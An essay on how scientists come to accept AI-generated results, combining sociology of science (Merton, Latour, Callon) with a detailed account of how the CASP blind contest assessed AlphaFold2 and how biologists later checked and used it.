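# How scientific communities accept results produced by AI

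## Two accounts of how scientists come to accept a result

AI systems now produce kinds of results that once came only from scientists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university partners, generates research ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Other systems prove mathematical theorems. Researchers have to decide whether to believe each result, whether to publish it and whether to build on it.

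Scientists normally decide whether to accept a result largely through their dealings with the people who produced it. A biologist with a surprising finding gives talks about it, answers the referees' objections and loses standing if the finding turns out to be wrong. AlphaFold can do none of this. A language model can write a fluent answer to a referee, but it has no standing to lose if the answer is wrong. Belief in an AI result must therefore rest on tests that treat every result alike, on people who stake their own reputations on it, or, most likely, on some mixture of the two. Sociologists of science argued over these possibilities long before AI systems wrote papers.

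### What acceptance consists of

Researchers accept a result when they treat it as reliable enough to publish, use or build on. Acceptance can involve several separate acts: other scientists may judge the result correct, a journal or conference may publish it, and researchers may use it as a tool or premise in their own work. They may also credit somebody with it, which is harder when a machine did most of the work than when a human made the discovery.

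These acts need not come in that order, and one can happen without the others. In *Science in Action*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1987) retells the story of N-rays, a form of radiation that the physicist René Blondlot announced in Nancy at the start of the twentieth century. N-rays do not exist, but reputable journals published Blondlot's papers. For a few years there were theories about N-rays and practical applications for them, including supposed cures for diseases, and Blondlot received the credit. Latour also describes John Whittaker, a computer scientist visiting the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 1985, whose programs took the double-helix shape of DNA for granted. Whittaker used that result every day without needing to judge it.

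### Merton and impersonal criteria

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton set out four norms that scientists regard as binding. Merton wrote when German physicists with Nazi sympathies were claiming that "Aryan" science was good and all other science was bad, and the essay is partly a defence against them. No one had codified the norms, so Merton inferred them from what scientists write about their calling and from their indignation when a colleague breaks the rules.

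Universalism, the norm that matters most here, requires scientists to judge a claim, whatever its source, by "preestablished impersonal criteria", which for Merton means agreement with observation and with previously confirmed knowledge. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities are irrelevant. As Merton notes, a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia, and someone who hates the English cannot repeal the law of gravitation. In his view, even breaches of the norm show that scientists accept it. When French, German and English scientists denounced one another's work during the First World War, they accused the enemy of nationalist bias, which would not have been a criticism unless they thought science should be free of it.

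The remaining norms describe how the judging works. Organised scepticism asks scientists to suspend belief until they have examined a claim by empirical and logical standards. "Communism", in Merton's special sense, makes findings common property, so a discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Disinterestedness depends on fellow experts, who can check the results and to whom scientists answer for what they publish. Merton thought this accountability, rather than unusual honesty among scientists, made fraud very rare in science.

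Taken literally, universalism disposes of the puzzle about AI. If the source of a claim is irrelevant, then it makes no difference that the source is a machine, and the usual criteria apply. Merton even extended the norm to the question of who may take part in science, with the story of Charles II telling the Royal Society to admit John Graunt, a tradesman, and any others like him. (Whether the invitation reaches beyond human beings is not something Merton had reason to ask.)

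The norm of disinterestedness applies less well to AI. Accountability to peers discourages bad claims before anyone has tested them, because scientists who care about esteem will check their work first. An AI system does not care about esteem, so accountability can deter only the people who run it, and how strongly it deters them depends on whether they have put their names to the result. Merton also thought that scientists have more incentive to evade the norms when they address the public directly, because lay people cannot check their claims. A company that announces its AI's discovery in a press release is closer to that situation than to ordinary research, where peers check the claims.

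The four norms describe how scientists should behave, and scientists fall short of them. Looking mainly at the social sciences, Hillmert argues in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science* that researchers increasingly recognise the norms but have not fully put them into practice. The norms also leave open how scientists settle a dispute when the agreed criteria do not yet point to an answer.

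### Latour, Callon and the recruiting of allies

Latour starts from those disputes. Once scientists agree on a fact, it is easy to explain their agreement by saying that the fact is true. Nobody can use that explanation during the dispute, because the truth of the claim is still in question. Latour therefore tells researchers who study science to follow it "in the making", before the dispute is settled, and to watch what the participants do to settle it.

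One of Latour's examples comes from James Watson's memoir of the search for the structure of DNA. Watson had built a promising model using the chemical forms of the DNA bases given in textbooks. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who shared his office, objected that the textbooks were wrong, although the literature was nearly unanimous in supporting them. By his own account, Watson sided with Donohue and gave up the model because Donohue knew more about hydrogen bonds than almost anyone, had worked for years on the crystal structures of small molecules, and in six months had never sounded off on a subject he knew nothing about. Watson's judgement was correct, although it was a judgement about a person, of the sort that universalism is supposed to exclude.

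The next model had to get past Donohue again, then Francis Crick, then their superiors and rivals, including Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin, who had the X-ray photographs. Each of them looked for a fault and ended up supporting the structure. Latour describes scientists who build a fact as recruiting allies, which include instruments and earlier findings as well as people. For instance, the measured ratios of the four bases had been an isolated curiosity until the new model explained them, and then they counted as evidence for it. When a claim has enough allies and no one finds it worthwhile to object anymore, it becomes a "black box". Latour takes the term from cybernetics, the study of control systems, where people draw a box in place of machinery or a set of commands that is too complex, and need to know only what goes in and what comes out. The double helix was a black box in this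 sense for Whittaker in 1985.

Latour uses two further ideas to explain how objectors fit in. A spokesperson is anyone who speaks on behalf of people or things that do not speak for themselves. A shop steward who tells a manager that the workers will strike is one example. The physicist Raymond Davis is another. He used a tank in a South Dakota gold mine to count solar neutrinos, which are particles from the sun. A visitor sees only marks on paper that record the clicks of a Geiger counter, and needs Davis to explain that the marks represent neutrinos. A spokesperson's authority depends on the link to whoever or whatever they represent. A trial of strength is an objector's attempt to break that link. The manager, for example, might offer a few workers a pay rise to see whether they still want to strike.

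The American physicist Robert Wood carried out such a trial on N-rays. He visited Blondlot's laboratory and watched the rays register on a screen, as other visitors had. Then, in the dim light, he secretly removed the aluminium prism that the apparatus was supposed to need, and Blondlot went on reporting the same results. Physicists stopped asking what place N-rays had in physics and began to ask about self-deception in experimenters. In Latour's terms, Blondlot went from being an objective representative of the rays to being a man talking about his own wishes. For Latour, "objective" and "subjective" describe whether a spokesperson's claims have survived the trials so far, and a later trial can change which word applies.

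Disputing a result also takes money and time. Latour imagines a visitor who refuses to believe that a professor's sample is endorphin, a substance from the brain with effects like those of morphine. The visitor questions the label on the vial, then the purification columns, then the machine that checks purity, and finds that each rests on older and more widely trusted science. Eventually the visitor has to give in or build a rival laboratory. Few people can afford to build one, which is one reason disputes end.

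In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Michel Callon (1986) divided the recruiting process into four stages, using a case from the Brittany coast. In the early 1970s, three French marine researchers returned from Japan, where they had seen growers raise scallops by letting the larvae attach to underwater collectors. Scallop stocks in St Brieuc Bay were falling, and the researchers asked whether the local species would attach in the same way.

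In the opening stage, which Callon calls problematisation, the researchers described everybody's interests so that all of them depended on answering this one question: the fishermen needed a future catch, other scientists needed knowledge of a species they had neglected, and the scallops had to survive. The next stage, interessement, was the work of holding the parties to these roles and keeping rival influences away from them. The researchers used net bags on towlines to keep starfish away from the larvae, and meetings and graphs of the declining stock to hold the fishermen's representatives to their role.

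Enrolment follows if the parties accept their roles. The researchers tried different depths and materials, and some larvae did attach themselves, though never as many as in Japan. Nobody had said in advance how many would be enough. Scientific colleagues found the experiment convincing. Their only condition was that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had predicted the behaviour. The colleagues therefore dealt with the evidence and the credit for earlier work in the same conversation, which is relevant to later disputes about credit for AI results.

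In the last stage, mobilisation, a few members of each group come to represent the whole group. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and the scientists who attended conferences represented their field. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, the three researchers could speak for all three groups.

In the following years, however, the larvae stayed away from the researchers' collectors. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the project had been protecting on the sea floor. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the funding bodies grew sceptical.

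### What recruitment leaves unexplained

The main objection to Latour's account is that recruiting support does not by itself explain why some tests favour a claim and others go against it. These two failures look odd if recruitment is what turns claims into facts. Blondlot had the journals, the theorists and the supposed medical uses on his side, while Wood arrived with a suspicion. The researchers at Brest had already won over colleagues, delegates and funders when the collectors came up empty. Anyone who counted backers beforehand would have predicted the wrong outcome both times.

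Latour replies that the allies include things, which no one can win over by talking. Callon insists that the researchers needed the "complicity of the scallops" as much as that of the fishermen. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, Latour argues that such studies have added reality to science by showing how many nonhuman things take part in laboratory work. On this view, Blondlot lost because he did not have N-rays among his allies.

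The reply is fair, but it moves the explanation much closer to the one any marine biologist would have offered, that the claim about the scallops failed because the larvae did not attach themselves. The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, attacked Callon's scallops paper and a similar paper by Latour about automatic door closers. According to the summary in Latour and Callon's *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992), the charge is that the two papers bring back naturalism and technical determinism, meaning explanations in which nature or machinery settles the matter on its own. Callon's text gives the charge some support. Callon attributes the excuses for the empty collectors (currents, predators, disease) to the researchers, but states as plain fact that the collectors were empty. He presumably took this on the researchers'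 word, and so relied on the spokespersons whose authority he was studying.

David Bloor raised a different objection. He had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and Callon extended this principle of symmetry to cover nature and society together. Bloor thought this extension blurred the difference between a thing and what people believe about it. Two scientists can face the same thing and form different beliefs about it, and a sociologist has to explain that difference. Latour's *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998) acknowledges a debt to Bloor but rejects his definition of the social world as impossible. Callon had already given grounds for such a rejection by arguing that sociologists agree about classes, norms and interests no better than scientists agree about scallops, so "society" is not settled enough to explain everything else.

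The objectors seem to be right on the narrow point. Wood may also have been recruiting allies, but that does not explain why Blondlot's readings stayed the same without the prism. Explaining that requires saying that there were no N-rays. Latour is more convincing about the time before the decisive test, when people do not yet know the answer and must choose whom to trust, which tests to run and how much evidence is enough. Merton's criteria are also of limited help at that stage. Nobody at Brest could work out from "agreement with observation" how many larvae counted as a success.

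A related worry is that readers may take Latour's method as a way of discrediting science, since identifying the people who promoted a result can make it look like mere promotion. Latour (2004), in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, asked whether scholars really had a duty "to add fresh ruins". The inference would be a bad one in any case, because the double helix had energetic promoters and is correct.

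### Tests, sponsors and five questions

In this report, an impartial test is an evaluation in which set criteria determine the outcome, regardless of who produced the result. A sponsor is a person or organisation that selects, presents, defends or vouches for an AI result before other scientists. Latour would reject the contrast between tests and sponsorship. He sees a test as an especially good way of winning allies, because people who have watched a claim survive a tough trial find it hard to go on doubting. Wood's trick with the prism fits both descriptions. Latour treats it as a trial of strength, but it was also a blind test, since Blondlot did not know that the prism was gone, and Merton could have cited it as an example of an impersonal criterion.

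Most real cases involve both tests and sponsors. Google DeepMind, for example, acted as AlphaFold's sponsor when it chose to enter the system in a contest, but other people had written the rules of that test. The distinction is still useful because a test can fail by measuring the wrong thing, while a sponsor can be mistaken or self-interested, or can show only the successes. Five questions help to tell how much tests and sponsors each contributed to the acceptance of a particular AI result.

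1. Who set the test? Blondlot's own demonstrations satisfied visitors until Wood devised a different one. A developer that designs the evaluation of its own system may be entirely honest and still see what it hopes to see.

2. Did the evaluators know where the result came from? Such knowledge can help, as it helped Watson to weigh Donohue's objection. But it makes it hard to separate the merits of a result from the fame of its makers, or from a prejudice against machines.

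3. Who chose what to submit? If a person picks the best of a hundred outputs, the evaluation measures the system and that person's judgement together, and it does not reveal how good the other ninety-nine were.

4. Who spoke for the result? Somebody has to explain what an AI system's output means and answer the objections to it. It matters whether that person understands the result well enough to defend it, and what he or she stands to gain or lose.

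5. What would have counted as failure? The researchers at Brest had no agreed number of larvae below which they would have had to give up the claim, and their colleagues accepted the number that happened to turn up. Where no possible outcome would have sunk a claim, a good outcome is weak evidence for it.

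## How the CASP blind test assessed AlphaFold

AlphaFold's reputation comes largely from its results in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) contest. The organisers had settled most of these five questions more than twenty years before DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) entered.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. What the protein does in a cell depends on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, quickly and in bulk, but measuring the shape takes expensive equipment and often years of work, and sometimes fails. Because the sequence determines the shape, researchers have tried for half a century to calculate the shape from the sequence.

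In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but the new methods performed much worse in practical use. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of the successes were "postdictions", in which the predictors already knew the structure. This need not have been fraud, because a researcher who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer, and sincerely conclude that the method works. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues set up CASP so that predictors would have to work without knowing the answers.

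The early rounds went badly for the predictors. After the first, the organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong", and the *New York Times* headlined its report on the second "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Entries in CASP could clearly fail, and most entries on difficult proteins failed for many years.

### How a round works

CASP runs every two years. Before each round, laboratories offer the organisers "targets", which are proteins whose structures they have just measured but not published, or expect to measure soon. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 groups in 15 countries offered 65 proteins and protein complexes for the 2020 round, CASP14. The organisers cancelled eight of them because the laboratories did not finish in time. CASP's 2026 call for targets requires laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, public databases and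 conference materials until the predictions have been submitted.

The organisers then publish only the sequence. Research groups usually have three weeks to send back their predicted structures, called models. Automatic servers, which work without human help, have 72 hours. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the official overview of CASP14, reports these deadlines.

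The predictors submit their models without knowing the answers. Once the laboratories have delivered their measurements, the organisers pass these and the models to independent assessors. The assessors see group numbers instead of names, so they do not know whose work they are marking. They may not compete in the category they judge (CASP, 2026). Afterwards the organisers publish all the models and scores, and the participants discuss them at a conference.

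Some assessors in 2020 may have guessed that DeepMind had submitted the best models, since it had already won in 2018. Such guesses matter less than they would in peer review, because a computer program calculates the main score.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is the Global Distance Test total score, or GDT_TS, which dates from the third round in 1998. A program lays the model over the measured structure so that they match as closely as possible. It then compares the positions of the alpha carbons. Each amino acid has one of these atoms, so together they trace the path of the chain. The formula is

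GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where Pd is the percentage of alpha carbons in the model that lie within d ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are a little under four ångströms apart.) Suppose that 60 per cent of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 85 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is then (60 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 85.

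An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error across atoms, so a few very large errors can dominate it. For example, a model of a 100-amino-acid protein might place 90 amino acids perfectly but put a loose tail of ten 30 ångströms away from where it should be. With the correct part aligned, the root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 ångströms, which looks like a failure. The GDT_TS is 90, which better reflects how much of the model is right.

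Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A model that scores around 20 is largely random. At around 50, the chain follows the correct overall course, and at around 70, most of the local course is correct too. Above 80, more and more of the finer details are also correct.

Nobody expects a score of 100, because the measurements themselves contain errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 90, where the best results on the easiest targets had levelled off in earlier rounds. They count any model above 90 as competitive with experiment, while Lupas and colleagues reserve that description for scores above 95. The organisers' announcements about AlphaFold used the threshold of 90.

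### From CASP13 to CASP14

Progress largely stopped after the fifth round and did not resume until the twelfth, in 2016. The later improvement came from better use of evolutionary data. If two amino acids tend to mutate together across related proteins, they probably touch in the folded chain, and neural networks proved good at predicting the distances between amino acids from such patterns. In CASP13, in 2018, the best scores on the hardest targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind entered for the first time, with the original AlphaFold, and won, to general surprise. AlphaFold's lead was unusually large, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

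Most people in the field expected steady improvement from there. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist who had developed a competing approach, thought typical scores might reach 70 to 90 by 2022. In AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post written just after the conference, he recalls that he had not expected most targets to pass 90 until the end of the decade.

In CASP14, 97 research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted over 67,000 predictions. The assessors divided the proteins into 96 separately scored units, many of them domains, which are compact parts of a protein. DeepMind entered a redesigned system, AlphaFold2, as group 427, and its median score was 92.4. Its predictions for about two thirds of the targets reached the level that the organisers consider competitive with experiment, and another group scored higher on only four targets.

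The gap was widest on the difficult proteins. For targets with no detectable relative of known structure, AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80, while the next best model scored below 60. Other groups had also improved considerably since 2018. The automatic servers in CASP14 did about as well as the best groups in CASP13, so the field had roughly caught up with the first AlphaFold by the time AlphaFold2 appeared.

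DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold2 as an automatic server, so its staff had the full three weeks and were free to intervene. Strictly speaking, then, the scores measure the system together with the people running it. But DeepMind could not hide its failures, because other people had chosen the targets and it had to submit its models before anyone could tell it which were good.

### The suspicion of cheating and target T1100

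In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to look at the early results, and group 427's were hard to believe. The assessor Nick Grishin told the meeting that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". It was reasonable to suspect a leak, because for most targets somebody already had the structure or was about to have it.

Andrei Lupas, another assessor, could check AlphaFold's accuracy with data from his own group at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen. The group had grown crystals of a receptor from the cell membrane of the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus* and recorded how the crystals scattered X-rays, but had failed for almost a decade to work out the receptor's structure from the data.

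Their difficulty is known as the phase problem. X-rays passing through a crystal produce a pattern of spots. The brightness of a spot gives the strength of the wave that made it, but the detector does not record the wave's phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives. Crystallographers need both strength and phase to calculate where the atoms are. One way around the problem is molecular replacement. The crystallographer takes a model of the protein, or of a similar one, finds how it would sit in the crystal, calculates phases from it and combines these with the recorded brightnesses. This works only if the model is already close to the real structure.

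The receptor became target T1100, and Lupas and colleagues reasoned that "surely there was no way to cheat on this". No one had the structure, so no one could leak it to group 427. A model that merely looked plausible would not be enough, since it had to fit measurements the predictors had never seen.

With AlphaFold2's models, Lupas's group solved the structure readily. AlphaFold2 scored about 80 on this target and the next best groups about 55. The other models had the right overall shape but strayed from the real structure in too many places to be much use for molecular replacement. (The competition was also less varied than the list of entrants suggests. Twelve of the top twenty groups on this target had submitted the output of a single public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, in some cases with small changes.)

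A sceptic could raise two objections to this test. First, the score of 80 compares AlphaFold2's model with a structure that the same model had helped to produce, so Lupas's group might simply have reproduced the model. The score is some reassurance, because a structure that only reproduced the model would match it much more closely. Second, the assessors picked this target to test one group, after seeing that group's other results, which is not how a contest with fixed rules normally works. But they picked it to catch the group out, every other group received the same sequence, and the X-ray data decided the outcome. It was what Latour calls a trial of strength, conducted without DeepMind's knowledge.

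Lupas then became one of the most prominent scientists to vouch for the result in public. He and his colleagues write that they find the advance "absolutely astounding" and had stressed this repeatedly in the media coverage of CASP14. Lupas had also benefited from AlphaFold2, which gave him a long-awaited structure. He was still a much better witness than anyone at DeepMind could have been, because he had helped to judge the models when they were identified only by number and had supplied a test that could have shown them to be wrong.

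Other laboratories also used predicted models to solve structures during the round. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference, reports that Henning Tidow's group had worked on a bacterial membrane protein for about two years and solved its structure within hours of receiving DeepMind's models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count three difficult crystal structures that experimenters solved with CASP14 models, and a fourth that they derived from electron microscopy data.

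### When the measured structure was the one at fault

A contest like CASP treats the measured structures as the correct answers. One of AlphaFold2's worst results, a score of about 47, led researchers to question that assumption.

The target was T1029, a protein from a cyanobacterium. The laboratory had determined its structure by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which detects pairs of hydrogen atoms that lie close together. Researchers then look for a shape that fits all the pairs. In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on the original structure, went back to the NMR signals. They scored every structure on how well it accounted for the signals, on a scale where 0 is the fit of a randomly flexing chain and 1 is the best fit that the data allow. The experimental structure scored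 at most 0.27. More than half of the models submitted for this target scored higher, and the best of them, which was not one of AlphaFold2's, scored 0.57.

The team found that the original analysis had left out many signals. They reanalysed the data, using AlphaFold2's models as a guide, and produced a revised structure that fitted the data much better. AlphaFold2's score rose from 47 to about 90 when measured against the revised structure.

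That rise alone would prove little because AlphaFold2 had guided the revision, but two other comparisons avoid this problem. The original structure had already scored worse than half of the competing models before the revision. AlphaFold2's model also agreed better than the original structure with separate measurements of the directions of certain chemical bonds, even though the laboratory had used those measurements to build the original.

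AlphaFold2 is not always right when it disagrees with an experiment. It scored about 67 on another NMR target, T1027, an enzyme that produces light in a small sea creature, and the experimental structure fitted the signals better than any of the models did. The enzyme moves between several shapes, and AlphaFold2 may have predicted one that it adopts only rarely.

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, in earlier rounds one could usually assume that the model was wrong when it differed from the measurement. By 2020 the best models were so close to the measurements that this assumption was no longer safe. Osnat Herzberg's group, for instance, noticed that AlphaFold2's model of a viral protein differed from their own structure at a single amino acid. They checked their data and found that the mistake was in their structure.

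### Why other predictors believed the result

By the end of the conference, most attendees accepted that AlphaFold2's models were right, although DeepMind had not yet published the method and almost nobody outside the company had used it.

The other predictors were best placed to find fault with the result, and they had reason to want to. AlQuraishi, who was "in shock" at the meeting, told Quanta Magazine that many of those present were in denial (*How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, 2024). Yet in his blog post he reports that the predictors, whose own research AlphaFold2 had partly made obsolete, agreed more widely that the advance was important than people in more distant fields did. They had attempted the same proteins in the same weeks, so they knew how hard the targets were.

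CASP's design had also dealt with several objections in advance. DeepMind had not chosen a flattering measure, since the organisers had been using GDT_TS for over twenty years. The organisers compared the 2020 targets with known structures and found them harder than those of the preceding rounds, which addressed AlQuraishi's worry that 2020 might have been an easy year. The other groups' low scores also suggested that the targets were hard. According to the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a structure picked at random from the recent additions to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

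CASP's work on the coronavirus shows how much its assessment depended on experimentally measured structures. Early in the pandemic, CASP participants worked together to model ten SARS-CoV-2 proteins whose structures were unknown. To choose the best model of each, they used programs that estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the true structure. When experimenters later solved two of the proteins, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that programs which look for agreement among models went wrong because AlphaFold's were so different from the rest.

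The predictors accepted the result without knowing how AlphaFold2 worked. AlQuraishi complains that DeepMind's presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", and contrasts it with 2018, when the company gave enough detail for others to reproduce its results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that the talk fell short of what CASP expects, and that CASP cannot in practice force anyone to release code. DeepMind published the method and much of the code the year after the talk. Its secrecy lost it goodwill but does not seem to have made many predictors doubt the scores, presumably because a correct prediction of an unknown structure is good evidence whatever method produced it.

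### What CASP14 left out, and the word "solved"

CASP's organisers announced the result in a press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). At the conference, Moult declared the problem "largely solved", and people began to argue about the word "solved" almost at once.

Most proteins work in combination with others, but AlphaFold2 predicted only single chains. The press release mentions this in a note to editors at the end. CASP14 also had a category for protein complexes, where progress since 2018 was small. One target was an antibody attached to a protein on the surface of the chickenpox virus. The laboratory studying this complex mainly wanted to know how the two fitted together, and no group put the antibody in the right place. The best entries still received high scores for overall similarity to the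 actual structure. The groups modelled the viral protein well because it has well-studied relatives, and it dominated the score because it is much larger than the antibody fragment. The scores measured overall similarity correctly, but someone who read only those figures would have thought that the predictions had succeeded.

In *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020), the crystallographer John Helliwell raises a related worry about single proteins. He distinguishes a protein's fold, the path of its chain, from its structure, the position of every atom. GDT_TS measures the fold, but a protein's function and the way drugs bind to it depend on the detailed structure, so Helliwell wants the claim of experimental accuracy checked case by case and atom by atom. He also points out that about a third of proteins contain metals, which AlphaFold2 did not predict. His objection has some force, but AlphaFold2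 also did well on the details. AlQuraishi reports that half of its models had a typical error of under 2.1 ångströms across all atoms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that it accurately modelled the parts of several proteins that hold zinc or haem, even though the calculation included neither.

Other critics said that AlphaFold2 had not solved the "folding problem" because it uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins as well as the protein's own, while a real protein folds without that information. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that on the hardest CASP14 targets the best models were no less accurate when few related sequences were available. But in DeepMind's own tests on a larger set, accuracy fell when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some models were accurate even with a single one.

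The deepest disagreement is over the folding process. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal argued that a protein chain has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by random search, so it must follow a particular pathway. On this view, a real solution would describe the pathway, but AlphaFold2 predicts only the final shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call Levinthal's argument fallacious because a chain's energy falls as it folds, which is enough to guide it. They may well be right, but their reply shows only that one can predict the final shape without knowing the route. Biologists still have to find out how proteins fold and why they sometimes misfold and cause disease. AlQuraishi, who defends the word "solution", agrees that the folding process is a completely different problem and remains open.

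Lupas and colleagues think such objections are mostly semantic, and they are largely right. The CASP14 results support the statement by Kryshtafovych and colleagues that the problem "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". But CASP's procedure specifies how to score a model, not what score would amount to a solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that a score above 50 usually means a correct fold, and that by this older standard the problem had already been solved for most targets in the 2018 round. In 2020 the organisers applied a much higher standard, and AlphaFold2 met it on two thirds of the targets. The press release's "revolution" in medical research was a forecast that CASP14 could not test.

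AlQuraishi's defence of the word includes a prediction. He argued that the scientific core of the problem had been solved, and that complexes, unusual proteins and probably alternative shapes were now engineering problems, meaning that experts knew what to do and only needed the resources to do it. Later CASP rounds give some idea of how accurate his prediction was.

### CASP since 2020

In CASP15, in 2022, the accuracy of predicted complexes rose enormously, mainly through methods that other groups had built around AlphaFold2. In CASP16, in 2024, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 models, and the organisers saw signs of a plateau. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA, deep learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when there was no related structure to work from.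 Five years after AlphaFold2, *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* (2025) still lists some mutations, proteins with several stable shapes, and motion in solution among the model's failures. These may all be engineering problems in AlQuraishi's sense, but some are taking a long time to solve.

In response, the organisers focused CASP17, in 2026, on the areas where deep learning still does poorly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, small molecules, RNA, and proteins that take several shapes. As a rule of thumb, they told laboratories that a protein is probably not a suitable target if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, can already model it well. This is a sensible way to find out what remains to be done, but choosing harder targets also means that average scores from 2026 will not be comparable with those from 2020.

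On 30 November 2026, the day the CASP17 conference opened in Rome, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their models. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the news, and the report gives rankings without scores. Rankings alone don't show how accurate the predictions were, because a team can rank first in a category where everyone does badly. Before the round, CASP had described immune complexes as "a major failure area" for current methods.

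CASP's funding looks less secure than its reputation. For years it relied partly on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. CASP17 went ahead a year later. Its web pages still name an NIH institute as sponsor, but this is in the site's standard footer and does not show that the grant continued.

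The contest has also grown closer to the people it assesses. John Jumper, who presented AlphaFold2 at the 2020 conference, and David Baker, whose group came second that year, now sit on CASP's scientific advisory board. Advisers do not mark the entries, and a prediction contest needs advice from leading predictors, but DeepMind is no longer the outsider it was when CASP first tested its work.

The problem that led to CASP's founding has come back. In late 2026 several developers and researchers reported that general-purpose AI models could predict protein structures. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang, 2026) describes a benchmark in which such models, given the same task as entrants in the early CASP rounds, beat the best automatic methods of the time. But the answers to those rounds have been public for decades, and the models may have been trained on them,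 which would make their successes postdictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. Relying on databases does not in itself discredit a method, since AlphaFold2 also uses related sequences. Finding out how much of the models' remaining success comes from memory will require testing them on proteins whose structures have not been published.

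## How biologists came to use and check AlphaFold after the contest

After the CASP14 conference in December 2020, the other contestants believed AlphaFold2's scores, but nobody outside DeepMind could run the program. They had heard a short talk outlining the method, and DeepMind had not said when it would release the code. Some researchers worried that DeepMind, as a private company, might not release it at all. A biologist usually cares about one particular protein, which was almost certainly not among the few dozen used in CASP. CASP14 could show that AlphaFold2 was accurate in general, but most biologists still had no prediction of their own protein to use or check.

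### From a talk to a public database

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in CASP14, tried to rebuild the method from the talk. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes their attempt to find out whether such accuracy was possible "outside of a world-leading deep learning company". They took five ideas from the talk, including training the whole network at once, from the sequence to the final coordinates. With no published method to copy, they tried many ways of combining these ideas. The best version, RoseTTAFold, processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates in parallel, and passes information back and forth among them.

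RoseTTAFold did better on the CASP14 targets than the groups that had finished behind DeepMind, though not as well as AlphaFold2. This comparison was not blind, because the target structures had already been released. The team therefore also entered CAMEO, a continuous contest that tests automatic servers on structures as laboratories submit them to the Protein Data Bank. Over five weeks in May and June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard targets. The team also tried its models on four sets of X-ray data that had not been solved by molecular replacement, the technique that Lupas's group had used on target T1100. It solved all four with RoseTTAFold's models and none with models from the laboratory's previous program.

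The new program also needed little computing power. According to the Institute for Protein Design's announcement, *RoseTTAFold* (2021), the program could compute a structure in as little as ten minutes on one gaming computer. DeepMind had reported using several graphics processors for days on a single prediction.

RoseTTAFold gave outsiders both a tool and a reason to believe DeepMind. A rival laboratory had used the ideas in DeepMind's talk, and its own predictions had become much more accurate. Neither leaked answers nor a trick that only DeepMind knew could explain that improvement.

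On 15 July 2021 *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper, *Nature* published DeepMind's, and DeepMind released its code. A post on the forum of Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, quotes a reviewer who found it "humorous" to think that competition had made DeepMind release its code, because DeepMind was already planning to do so well before the Baker laboratory's RoseTTAFold preprint appeared. Even if the reviewer is right about the plan, competition could still have affected the timing.

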